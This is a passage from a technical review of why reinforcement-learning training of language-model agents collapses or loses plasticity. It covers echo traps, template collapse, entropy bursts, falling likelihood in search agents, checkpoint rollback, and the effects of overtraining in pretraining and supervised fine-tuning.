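Faults in the environment can distort the reward too. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes rollouts that receive a poor reward because of container crashes or file-system errors rather than the policy's actions. If one rollout in a group of eight crashes and the other seven succeed, GRPO gives the crashed rollout an advantage of −2.65. Had it succeeded like the others, the group would have produced no gradient. Training for Solar Open 2 filters out such rollouts.

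### Repetitive reasoning and its warning signs

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models with PPO and GRPO on four tasks. In Bandit, the agent chooses once between two options with uncertain payoffs. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. In FrozenLake, it must cross slippery ice without falling into holes, and in WebShop, it buys products on a simulated shopping site. Runs lasted 100 to 200 rounds, with 16 rollouts for each of eight prompts.

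On Bandit and Sokoban, the agents improved at first and then collapsed. Early in Bandit training, the agents reasoned in varied ways about what the options might mean, but later they repeated the same phrases. The researchers call this an "Echo Trap", in which training keeps reinforcing a phrasing that once earned a reward. WebShop runs did not collapse, probably because the model already did fairly well on that task before RL.

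The spread of rewards within a group often changed before the average reward did. The table shows the timing in the PPO runs.

| Task | Reward spread | Average reward | Gradient spike |
|---|---|---|---:|
| FrozenLake | drops sharply at step 40 | collapses at step 90 | step 90 |
| Bandit | lowest around step 70 | peaks at step 120 | step 170 |
| Sokoban | collapses near step 10 | collapses near step 10 | step 110 |

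The warning is useful but ambiguous, because the spread also shrinks when an agent masters its task. In FrozenLake, the spread fell while performance was close to its best. Wang and colleagues describe the gradient spikes as a sign of irreversible collapse, since the runs rarely recovered afterwards. They didn't try retraining the collapsed models on anything else, so "irreversible" applies only to continuing a run with the same settings.

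Training only on the prompts with the widest reward spread helped. In FrozenLake with PPO, keeping the top 75% of prompts delayed collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it. The filtering helped GRPO less. The full remedy also drops the KL penalty and raises the upper clip limit.

The average length of the agents' reasoning also fell over 200 steps, from 307 to 90 tokens in Sokoban and from 66 to 18 in Bandit. The drop may be harmless in Sokoban, where an agent trained without any written reasoning scored 20.7%, against 21.5% with it, and did better on a version of the puzzle with new symbols. In Bandit, removing the reasoning lowered the score from 100% to 81%. Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning shrinks because a reward based only on success is the same whether the agent reasoned soundly or succeeded by lucky trial and error, and so does little to sustain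 reasoning.

### Reasoning that varies but ignores the input

*RAGEN-2*, the follow-up paper by Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), describes a failure it calls template collapse, which entropy can't detect. The agent's reasoning still varies from one rollout to the next, but it would fit any prompt equally well.

If $X$ is the input and $Z$ is the reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

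$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

The conditional entropy $H(Z\mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning $Z$ varies among rollouts for the same input $X$. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about which input produced it. Suppose a healthy agent has two different lines of reasoning for each of four prompts, with none shared between prompts. Its conditional entropy is ln 2 = 0.69 and its mutual information is ln 4 = 1.39. If a second agent uses the same two lines for all four prompts, its conditional entropy is still 0.69, but its mutual information is zero. High entropy also hid this problem in Moalla and colleagues' Atari agents, which took the same mix of actions in every state.

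Nobody can compute the mutual information of long texts exactly, so the researchers estimate it from the training rollouts. They take a piece of reasoning, compute its probability under its own prompt and under every other prompt in the batch, and compare the first with the average:

$$\log p(Z_i\mid X_i)-\log\frac1P\sum_{j=1}^{P}p(Z_i\mid X_j)$$

Here $P$ is the number of prompts. If a piece of reasoning has probability 0.02 under its own prompt and 0.002 under each of seven others, its average probability across the eight is 0.00425, and the natural logs of 0.02 and 0.00425 differ by 1.55. If it is equally probable under all eight, the difference is zero. In practice, the researchers divide the difference by the number of tokens and smooth the result over time. A simpler version counts how often the true prompt gives the reasoning its highest probability. With 64 prompts, random guessing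 would be right 1.56% of the time.

In runs of up to 400 rounds, mostly with a 3-billion-parameter model, this measure fell well before task success did, while conditional entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the measure's rank correlation with success was +0.39, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy.

That makes it a better monitor than entropy, but a correlation of 0.39 leaves a lot unexplained, and there are large exceptions. Choosing prompts by response length gave a high score of 0.91 on the simpler version of the measure, yet the agent solved only 16% of Sokoban puzzles and the run collapsed. Filtering individual rollouts raised success from 12.9% to 16.8% while the measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20. The measure tracks whether reasoning is specific to its prompt, not whether it is correct, so an agent that only copied out the question would score well.

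### Why the input might stop mattering

*RAGEN-2* traces template collapse to the imbalance that He and colleagues noted in single-turn training, where the KL penalty and entropy bonus gain influence as the rewards in a group become alike. These terms act on every rollout whatever the task, so they can wash out differences between inputs. If the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, the size of the reward gradient for a prompt $x$ has the limit

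$$\lVert g_{\text{task}}(x)\rVert\le C\sqrt{\text{Var}(R\mid x)}$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the rollouts' own gradients. If the standard deviation of the rewards falls from 0.5 to 0.05, this limit falls to a tenth, while the other terms stay the same size. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would restore the size of a weak signal, but it would magnify any noise in the rewards as well.

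To check this, the researchers sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance. The reward gradient grew from the lowest-variance group to the highest, and the gradient from the KL and entropy terms was about the same in all six.

The researchers also trained four agents on Sokoban. At each step, they ranked the prompts by reward variance and trained each agent on a different quarter. The agents trained on the two highest-variance quarters reached success rates of 21.1% and 19.5%, and the other two reached 10.7% and 11.0%. The mutual-information measure fell from 0.95 in the highest-variance quarter to 0.73 in the lowest. This is good evidence that reward differences keep the reasoning tied to the task, because the researchers controlled which prompts each agent learned from.

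There is less evidence that the KL and entropy terms cause the damage. Changing their strength mostly changed the entropy and rarely made the reasoning more specific to the input, although weakening them should help if they were the cause. In one comparison, the mutual-information measure fell in the baseline but stayed stable in runs with added KL or entropy regularisation. Noise in the rewards could produce the same drift without these terms.

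### Filtering by reward variance

The remedy is to update only on the prompts whose rollouts differ most in reward. At each step, the method ranks the prompts by reward variance and keeps the top ones until they account for a set share of the total variance, usually 90%. For example, if eight prompts have variances of 6, 5, 4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0, the first three account for 15 of the total 16, so the method drops the other five. A fixed quota would keep the same number of prompts even when most of them were no longer informative.

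The table gives the highest success rate each run reached, in percent, for the 3-billion-parameter model.

| Task | PPO | PPO, filtered | GRPO | GRPO, filtered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sokoban | 12.9 | 28.9 | 12.1 | 21.1 |
| FrozenLake | 67.0 | 77.9 | 70.9 | 67.9 |
| MetaMathQA (mathematics) | 92.6 | 93.2 | 91.2 | 92.4 |
| Countdown (number puzzles) | 97.9 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 97.9 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the two games. It also varied between the paper's experiments. On Sokoban with PPO, the filtered 3-billion-parameter agent reached from 23.6% to 38%, and the unfiltered one from 12.9% to 17%. Filtering cut the time per step by 26% to 41% because fewer rollouts went into the gradient.

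Filtering needs prompts that differ clearly in reward variance. In Sokoban, the standard deviation of reward variance across prompts was larger than its mean, so a filter could separate informative prompts from the rest. In one FrozenLake setting, the standard deviation was only a third of the mean, and filtering lowered success by 5 points. Filtering also stopped helping when the researchers made the ice so slippery that at least 80% of moves were random, because high variance then mostly reflected luck.

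These experiments suggest that the agents had too little useful training signal. The filter changes only the data that reaches the optimiser, so an agent that does better with it was still able to learn. However, the filter was on from the start of training, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether an agent that has already collapsed can still learn.

### Recurring bursts of entropy

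During single-turn training on mathematics, entropy usually falls and stays low. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, found that agents' entropy can instead rise and fall repeatedly. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on WebShop and on AlfWorld, a text game about household chores. They used GRPO and GIGPO, a GRPO variant for agents.

The cycle has three phases:

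1. Entropy falls as the agent learns the required format. The share of valid actions rises quickly and levels off. This phase was short or absent in the Llama models, which had already practised the format in an extra round of training before RL.
2. Entropy shoots up and reward stalls or drops. The agents repeat sentences and choose product options that don't exist on the page.
3. Entropy subsides as the agent again concentrates on rollouts that succeed, which sets up the next burst.

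Their explanation starts from the similarity of agent rollouts. Two attempts at the same chore contain many of the same observations and commands, and correct and wrong rollouts overlapped heavily when the researchers plotted their average hidden states. If $g_i$ is the gradient that would make rollout $i$ more probable, the interference between two rollouts is

$$g_i\cdot g_j=\sum_{k,k'}(q_{i,k}\cdot q_{j,k'})(h_{i,k}\cdot h_{j,k'})+\text{a term for the layers below}$$

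Here $h_{i,k}$ is the feature vector from which the model predicts token $k$ of rollout $i$, and $q_{i,k}$ is the prediction error, which is the one-hot vector of the chosen token minus the predicted probabilities. Similar features have a large dot product, the second product in the sum, which increases the interference when the prediction errors are also aligned. The same dot product appears in the output layer of a collapsed PPO agent.

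Summed over the group, the formula that Nguyen and colleagues used for pairs of responses gives the change in rollout $i$'s log-probability:

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_i)\approx\eta\sum_j A_j\,(g_i\cdot g_j)$$

Training can make a correct rollout less likely when a wrong rollout has a similar but longer gradient. Suppose the correct rollout has advantage 1 and a gradient of length 1, while the wrong one has advantage −1 and a gradient of length 2. If the cosine between the gradients is 0.8, their dot product is 1.6, and the correct rollout's log-probability changes by η(1 − 1.6) = −0.6η. If the cosine were 0.2, the change would be +0.6η. A wrong rollout can easily have the longer gradient, since the prediction error is larger for improbable tokens.

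In the last step, the most probable rollouts lose probability and entropy rises, the reverse of entropy collapse. For example, if the probability of the more likely of an agent's two plans falls from 0.8 to 0.7, entropy rises from 0.50 to 0.61 nats.

The equations hold in general, but measurements are needed to show whether they explain the bursts. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama agent on WebShop, wrong rollouts interfered with the rest of their group more than correct ones did just before a burst, and this pattern weakened or partly reversed afterwards. The average log-probability of valid rollouts also declined during training. The timing is consistent with interference starting the burst, but a comparison around one burst can't show that it did.

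During an entropy burst, a rollout may contain repeated sentences and still complete the task. The reward then reinforces the repetition along with everything else in the rollout. In several runs, these habits persisted after entropy had come down, and sometimes they grew stronger. Poor behaviour after a burst can therefore occur in a network that still learns well, because it was trained on bad examples.

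### Separating right from wrong rollouts

If similar features cause the interference, separating the features of correct and wrong rollouts should reduce it. Li and colleagues add a small classifier that reads the hidden state at each token and predicts whether the token comes from a correct rollout. The new objective is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SEAL}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SEAL}}$ is the classifier's average error, measured as cross-entropy, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The error also trains the agent's own layers, which pushes the two kinds of rollout apart. Developers can discard the classifier after training.

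The table shows success rates with GRPO, in percent.

| Model | AlfWorld | With SEAL | WebShop | With SEAL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 82.60 | 89.31 | 0.00 | 79.69 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 87.17 | 94.42 | 73.04 | 81.25 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 91.05 | 95.73 | 63.28 | 77.73 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 80.98 | 83.79 | 76.95 | 80.08 |

The rise from 0% to 79.69% reflects SEAL preventing a collapse more than it reflects an improvement in skill. The 1-billion-parameter Llama agent had been earning rewards on WebShop until a burst of entropy sent them to zero, and the same model reached 75% with GIGPO and no SEAL. Averaged over three runs, SEAL raised the larger Llama model's WebShop success from 67.1% to 77.0%, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained less than one percentage point, well within the variation between runs.

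SEAL also made the entropy curves smoother and reduced sentence repetition. These results support the interference account but don't settle it, because learning to predict success might improve an agent's features in other ways, as training a value network can. The classifier also can't separate a correct rollout from a wrong one over any opening text they share, because the hidden states there are identical but have opposite labels.

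### Search agents that unlearn correct searches

The same kind of interference can end a search agent's training run. Deng and colleagues trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 3B and 7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. All four models collapsed within 300 steps when trained with GRPO.

A decline in the probability of correct responses was an early sign of trouble. In the run described in most detail, this probability stayed flat at first while reward rose. From about step 60 to step 120 it declined slowly, while reward kept rising and gradients stayed normal in size. Then it dropped sharply, entropy jumped, and the gradients exploded. Response length and the share of valid searches hardly changed, so simple checks on behaviour would not have revealed the problem.

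By training step 140, about 60% of wrong responses began with a search that found the same documents as the first search in a correct response. Penalising those responses also made this first search less probable, even though the agent needed it. The first search was initially more probable than the action that followed it, but at around step 110 it became the less probable of the two. Less probable responses then produced larger gradients, which lowered their probability further.

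The researchers tested single updates by taking a checkpoint, applying one GRPO step for one question, and recording whether the correct responses to that question became more likely. They restored the weights before trying the next question. Between steps 120 and 140, the update made correct responses less likely for more than half of the questions. This test resembles a plasticity probe because it measures what a fixed amount of training achieves. But it uses the same task and the same faulty update rule, so the problem may be the rule rather than the network. Training copies of those checkpoints on written correct answers would help distinguish the two.

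Their remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when an update lowers the probability of an action in a response that did at least as well as the group average. For an action with tokens $k$, it is

$$\mathbf 1\Big[\sum_k\Delta_k>0\Big]\sum_k\max(0,\Delta_k),\qquad \Delta_k=\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y_k)-\log\pi_\theta(y_k)$$

If the log-probabilities of an action's three tokens change by −0.3, +0.1 and −0.1, the action's log-probability falls by 0.3, and the penalty is the sum of the two decreases, 0.4. If the second token had gained 0.5 instead, the action would have become more likely and the penalty would be zero. Unlike clipping, this penalty supplies a gradient that pushes the probability back up.

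A penalty weight of 0.01 only delayed collapse from about step 200 to step 220. With a weight of 0.2, training stayed stable past step 500. The table shows the average share of exactly correct answers on seven question sets.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3B base | 0.312 | 0.360 |
| 3B instruct | 0.336 | 0.441 |
| 7B base | 0.350 | 0.480 |
| 7B instruct | 0.396 | 0.483 |

A version that constrains the final answer's tokens less raised the 3-billion-parameter base model's score to 0.440, partly by encouraging the model to search more than once. The GRPO scores are earlier published results from the best checkpoint before collapse, so the collapse didn't lower them. The gains probably come largely from being able to train longer.

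Deng and colleagues call falling likelihood the core mechanism of the collapse. The success of LLDS shows that falling likelihood plays an important part, but something else could be causing the fall. Training-inference mismatch, for example, also produces biased updates, and a penalty on falling probabilities might limit the damage from those too. It is also unclear why entropy usually came back down in Li and colleagues' agents, while Deng and colleagues' search agents kept getting worse until they failed.

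### Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint

Entropy can still collapse in an agent, but developers may be able to save the run by returning to an earlier point in training. In *Long-MDR*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter research agent that searches the web and examines images. Its episodes could last 75 tool turns and fill a context of 128,000 tokens. After the first five steps, generating the rollouts for each training step took 25 minutes on average, so wasted steps meant a lot of lost time.

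The researchers limited episodes to 25 turns at first, then 50, then 75. Once the agent had the full allowance, entropy fell sharply and progress stopped. Their rule for detecting this compares averages over a window of $w$ updates:

$$\bar H_{u-w}-\bar H_u\ge\delta_H\quad\text{and}\quad|\bar a_u-\bar a_{u-w}|\le\delta_a$$

where $\bar H$ is the average entropy and $\bar a$ the average score for correct answers. Falling entropy alone doesn't trigger it, because an agent that is improving should also become more certain.

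When both conditions held for several checks in a row, they restored the weights and optimiser state from step 20, before the collapse. They then resumed training with an entropy bonus of 0.005 and a learning rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, down from 2 × 10⁻⁶. Entropy eventually recovered, the policy moved away from its reference more slowly, and validation scores rose above those of the original run.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. The resumed agent's final validation score was 42.3% with a limit of 75 turns. In the paper's main results, the score on the same benchmark was 35.7% with a limit of 50 turns, so the turn limit alone can change the score by several points. The researchers also changed the entropy bonus and the learning rate together, in a single run.

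### What a successful restart says about plasticity

Rolling back to the checkpoint from step 20 shows that this checkpoint could still learn, but not whether the collapsed weights could, because the rollback replaces them. NVIDIA's resets were more informative because they kept the stalled weights and changed the reference model and optimiser state.

Still, the restart is evidence against a steady loss of plasticity from the start of training. If that had happened, the step-20 checkpoint should have had much the same trouble, but it learned more under new settings. This suggests that any damage came late. However, 20 steps at two updates each is only 40 updates. The training run in *Long-MDR* was short despite its long episodes, so it provides almost no evidence about what thousands of updates would do.

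Researchers could get a clearer answer from four restarts, resuming from the step-20 weights and from the collapsed weights, each with the old and the new settings. If the collapsed weights recovered under the new settings, the network had kept its ability to learn. If the step-20 weights improved even under the old settings, the original collapse might have been due to chance.

### How far this resembles feature collapse

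In both small PPO agents and these language agents, updates meant for one situation change the policy in another because the two situations have similar features. The cause of that similarity may differ, however. Moalla and colleagues' Atari agents had lost the ability to tell states apart. In AlfWorld, two attempts to heat the same potato are alike, so a healthy network should give them similar features. High overlap between rollouts is therefore evidence of collapse only if it grows on a fixed set of inputs.

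The bursts that Li and colleagues saw also subsided without a reset. A network whose last layer had died completely could not have recovered without one, but recovery on the training task doesn't rule out a partial loss of plasticity.

Template collapse looks even more like the failure of the Atari agents, since behaviour becomes the same across inputs while entropy stays high. But the mutual-information measure is computed only from the text. A model could have rich features and still write the same boilerplate for every prompt because nothing in the reward discourages it.

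None of these agent studies followed effective rank over training or tested whether the agent could learn a new task. Gan and colleagues measured rank in web agents and found that it depended on the learning rate and wasn't a reliable indicator of skill. A useful next experiment would be to save checkpoints at the peak and end of each entropy burst, then train copies on an unrelated task. If each burst left the agent slower to learn, the cycles would be causing a loss of plasticity. If learning speed recovered after every burst, the lasting harm would be bad habits, which better examples might be enough to correct.

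### Large training runs in 2026

Companies now train agents with RL on a much larger scale than these experiments, and their reports treat stability mainly as a data and software problem. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes up to 32,000 environments running on about 400 machines. Because some episodes take far longer than others, the system lets different versions of the model generate rollouts at the same time and queues each rollout for training as soon as it finishes. This keeps the hardware busy but increases policy lag.

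*GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model trained in more than 10,000 software-engineering environments and on terminal and search tasks, describes two safeguards. The first is to pass the agent's original tokens to the trainer. If a system instead saves a rollout as text and tokenizes it again for training, it may split a word differently, and the trainer then computes probabilities for tokens the agent never chose. The second is to set upper and lower limits on the ratio between each token's probability under the trainer and its probability under the sampler.

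Queues can also bias what an agent learns, because short episodes finish first. At the start of a run, the trainer would receive mostly short episodes, and the agent might learn a false link between length and reward. Solar Open 2 generates several batches' worth of rollouts before the first update to give long episodes time to finish.

Two reports on coding agents suggest that RL at this scale can keep working. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that performed strongly on long programming tasks after further pretraining and then large-scale RL. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports that SWE-1.6 kept improving with more training steps after the company added environments and improved its data. That makes a severe loss of plasticity on coding tasks unlikely in that run, at least up to the point it had reached, but it doesn't show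 how easily the model could learn something other than coding. As a side effect of the training, the model overthought problems and checked its own work too often when Cognition's staff used it.

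## Do language models lose plasticity before RL begins?

Small language models lose plasticity during pretraining. Larger ones can gain less from RL if their supervised fine-tuning (SFT) runs too long. An RL run that stalls may therefore have started from weights that were already hard to improve.

### How quickly models learn Vietnamese

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained eight GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding embeddings. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in turn, then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which they chose because they expected the other eight languages to help little with it. They cleared the optimiser's running averages before each new language, so stale averages can't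 explain the results.

All eight models eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese, as measured by the area under the loss curve. The two smallest got worse from the first cycle. Larger models improved at first, because some of what they had learned from the other languages carried over. The area fell by 0.5% in the 53-million-parameter model, and by more than 1.5% in the largest, before rising.

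These changes are small, and the language that came just before the probe could matter about as much. The smallest model's area, for example, was 1.7% larger after Russian than after English. To time the turning point more precisely, the researchers added probes within cycles, but only after Chinese, German and Russian, three languages that helped with Vietnamese to a similar degree.

They then fitted a scaling law for the onset of the decline:

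$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters outside the embedding, and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks a model trains on before its probe results start to worsen. Doubling $P$ multiplies $T$ by about 1.77. The law predicts that probe results start to worsen at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and at about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Because $T$ grows more slowly than $P$, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale delays plasticity loss but can't prevent it.

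### Extending the law to much larger models

For a model with 314 billion parameters, a thousand times more than the largest one they trained, the law predicts that plasticity loss would begin at about 210 trillion tokens. That figure is little more than a guess, because the exponent has a standard error of 0.10 and was estimated from eight models. If the exponent were two standard errors lower or higher, a thousandfold increase in size would delay the onset by a factor of about 70 or 1,250, instead of 300.

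The same uncertainty affects the claim about diminishing returns. The exponent is only 1.7 standard errors from 1, the value at which the onset would grow in proportion to model size. A straight-line fit did predict left-out models less accurately than the power law, with a typical error of 31 blocks against 18. But the power law also fits some of its own data poorly. It predicts an onset of 32 blocks for the 53-million-parameter model, whose decline began after 54.

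The law also predicts when the decline starts but not how severe it becomes. The turning point is where the harm from further training overtakes the benefit of knowing more languages. Larger models might therefore reach this point later partly because they transfer more knowledge, even if their weights deteriorate just as early. Shortly after its turning point, the largest model still learned Vietnamese faster than it had after its first cycle.

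The experiment doesn't show how many RL updates would do the same damage. Pretraining tokens and RL rollout tokens give the network very different training signals, so one can't simply add their counts.

### Decline without changes of task

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained their 5-, 12- and 27-million-parameter models on a constant mixture of the eight languages. All three still became slower at learning Vietnamese. The 27-million-parameter model returned to its first probe result after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one at a time. Abrupt changes seem to speed up the loss of plasticity, but it also happens without them. This makes it less reassuring that gradual changes largely preserved plasticity in Liu and Mou's experiments, which were much shorter.

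The researchers looked for a cause inside the networks and didn't find one that fitted every model:

- Average weight size grew in most models, but in the 106-million-parameter model it shrank for 12 cycles after the decline had begun.
- More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model went dormant. In the 12-million-parameter model, dormancy stopped rising after the fifth cycle while plasticity kept falling.
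- Some attention heads came to spread their attention almost evenly over the text, and others fixed on a few positions. The share of heads fixed on a few positions rose in one model and fell in another.

They did not report effective rank, so the study is evidence of plasticity loss but not of feature collapse.

### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a related problem in OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. They fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pretraining to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the 2.3-trillion-token one, and about 2% lower on several reasoning and question-answering tests. It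 did no better than a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. It did not appear in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The Vietnamese scaling law predicts onset at about 9 trillion tokens for a model of that size, so the result is consistent with the law but is a weak test of it. Springer and colleagues note that Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens. According to the scaling law, a model of that size would already be past its onset.

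One experiment tested why longer pretraining could hurt by training models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then adding random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with more pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

A simplified two-layer linear network helps explain this. It learns features one at a time, strongest first, and then receives random noise of size $\gamma$ in every weight. If the network has width $d$, learning a further feature of strength $\sigma$ changes the loss after the noise by at least

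$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma)\,\sigma$$

With a width of 100 and noise of 0.05, the first term is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 can then lower the loss by up to 3, but learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by at least 0.06. Each new feature increases the loss caused by noise, and the later features are too weak to offset that increase.

Much of the harm in these experiments was forgetting rather than loss of plasticity. When Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each small model, long pretraining still worsened performance on the new task in two of six cases, both text-classification tasks. In four cases, it worsened the model's predictions of ordinary web text after fine-tuning. A lower learning rate can reduce forgetting, but it may also leave the model worse at the new task.

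### Is the learning rate to blame?

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, and several 2026 papers suggest that this makes a model fragile. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) connects this fragility to sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. Plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ becomes unstable when sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raises that limit from 20 to 200, so the weights can settle in a much sharper region.

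Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness in public checkpoints by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. In two models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant, but rose rapidly when the learning rate fell. In the smaller model, SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

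Learning-rate decay probably isn't the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, and the ones with more pretraining were still more fragile.

Leaving out learning rate decay can help, though. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compared a constant learning rate with several schedules that lowered it. The table gives the difference in average benchmark score between the constant rate and the best of the other schedules at each stage.

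| Model | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1B | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B, pretrained on 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |

The gains were small, but the order reversed in all three comparisons. The schedules with decay also led to regions two to three times as sharp.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, reduced sharpness more directly. Their optimiser computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which steers training towards flatter regions. The reasoning rests on an approximation for small weight changes:

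$$\text{forgetting}\approx\tfrac12\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in the weights during fine-tuning and $\kappa$ is the curvature in that direction. Forgetting is proportional to the curvature and to the square of the size of $\Delta$. In a 60-million-parameter model fine-tuned on code, the method cut forgetting by 80% at the same performance on code. Using it only for the last 50 billion tokens of training reduced a 1-billion-parameter model's forgetting after mathematics training by 31%.

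Weight decay during pretraining also affects plasticity. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters and found that more weight decay than the usual 0.1 gave better results after fine-tuning, sometimes despite a worse pretraining loss. It also lowered the rank of the matrices that determine where the model directs its attention, so lower rank accompanied better learning, at least up to a point. In one model family, very strong weight decay made the rank of other attention matrices collapse, and performance fell sharply.

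Han and colleagues define plasticity as the score after fine-tuning, so a head start from better pretraining would count as plasticity too. They also caution that a lower pretraining loss may matter more than plasticity in very large models trained for a very long time.

### Too much SFT before RL

SFT usually comes between pretraining and RL, and it can also be overdone. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100,000 mathematics examples. They compared checkpoints after 2 and 32 epochs, though few developers would repeat the same examples 32 times. They used a constant learning rate and no weight decay to make the effect of overtraining fully visible.

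The longer training slightly improved the usual measures, with accuracy on a standard mathematics test rising from 15.2% to 15.8%. But the average token entropy fell from 0.184 to 0.024, so the model had become almost certain of each next token. It also gained less from making several attempts at each problem. A small set of its weights had moved very far from their pretrained values.

The researchers then trained both checkpoints with GRPO. The 32-epoch model had much larger gradients throughout, yet its weights moved less. Its average score over eight benchmarks rose by 4.9 points, compared with 7.9 for the 2-epoch model.

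Weights can move little despite large gradients because the Adam optimiser adjusts for the size of recent gradients, so how far a weight moves depends mostly on whether successive gradients have the same sign. Ten gradients of 0.1 with the same sign move a weight further than ten gradients of 1 that alternate in sign. The over-trained model's gradients may have changed sign more often, though Liu and colleagues don't report testing this.

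They describe the smaller gain as a loss of plasticity, but entropy collapse explains it equally well, because it makes rollouts nearly identical and leaves GRPO little to learn from. Training both checkpoints on the same new written solutions would distinguish the two explanations, since neither checkpoint would then depend on its own rollouts.

### Repairing the model before RL

Their remedy, called Rejuvenation, moves the over-trained model part of the way back to the base model, the version from before SFT. It has three steps:

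1. Average every weight with its value in the base model. A weight that SFT moved from 0.02 to 0.10 becomes 0.06.
2. Find the neurons behind the overconfident predictions. The researchers run the base and over-trained models on the same responses and select the tokens where their entropies differ most. They then estimate how much each neuron raises the score of the chosen token.
3. Reset those neurons to their base values. For each selected token, the default is to take the 1% of neurons that contribute most.

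For neurons that write directly into the model's running representation of the text, the contribution to a token's score is

$$s_i=a_i\,(w_i\cdot d)$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, $w_i$ holds its outgoing weights, and $d$ is the direction that raises the token's score. A neuron with an activation of 4 and a dot product of 0.5 adds 2 to the score, which multiplies the token's odds by about 7.4. For other neurons, the method uses a rougher estimate based on gradients. The scores are good enough for ranking neurons, but they don't prove that a neuron caused the overconfidence, because later layers can cancel what earlier ones write.

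Resets in small RL agents gave units new random weights, but here they restore the pretrained values, so the model keeps most of its abilities. The table shows the average score over the eight benchmarks, in percent.

| Starting model | Before RL | After RL | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 epochs of SFT | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| 32 epochs of SFT | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 |
| 32 epochs, repaired | 5.4 | 17.5 | 12.1 |

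The gain of 12.1 points overstates the benefit, because the repair first lowered the score by 4.6 points, and part of the gain may just be RL recovering that loss. The final score, which is a better measure, was 2.6 points higher than without the repair but only 0.5 higher than after 2 epochs of SFT. Averaging the weights was enough to reach 17.0, so the neuron reset added little. Stopping SFT early would have worked about as well, if the developer had known when to stop. The repair takes a few minutes on one GPU, whereas finding the best stopping point can require running RL from several checkpoints.

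Liu and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter agent on τ-bench, where agents use tools to help simulated customers. The agent trained only on retail tasks, so the airline tasks test whether its skills carry over. The last column averages three question-answering benchmarks.

| Starting model | Retail after RL | Airline after RL | Other benchmarks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Moderate SFT | 78.3 | 16.1 | 60.3 |
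| Excessive SFT | 70.3 | 19.9 | 59.9 |
| Excessive SFT, repaired | 77.0 | 17.5 | 60.5 |

The repair recovered most of the loss on retail tasks. The paper says it matches or beats moderate SFT on both kinds of task, but the repaired agent scored slightly lower than the moderate SFT agent on retail, and the unrepaired agent had the best airline score. Without scores from before RL, these results also don't show how much each agent improved during RL. They suggest that the repair helps an over-trained agent, but they are weak evidence about plasticity.

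### One phenomenon or several?

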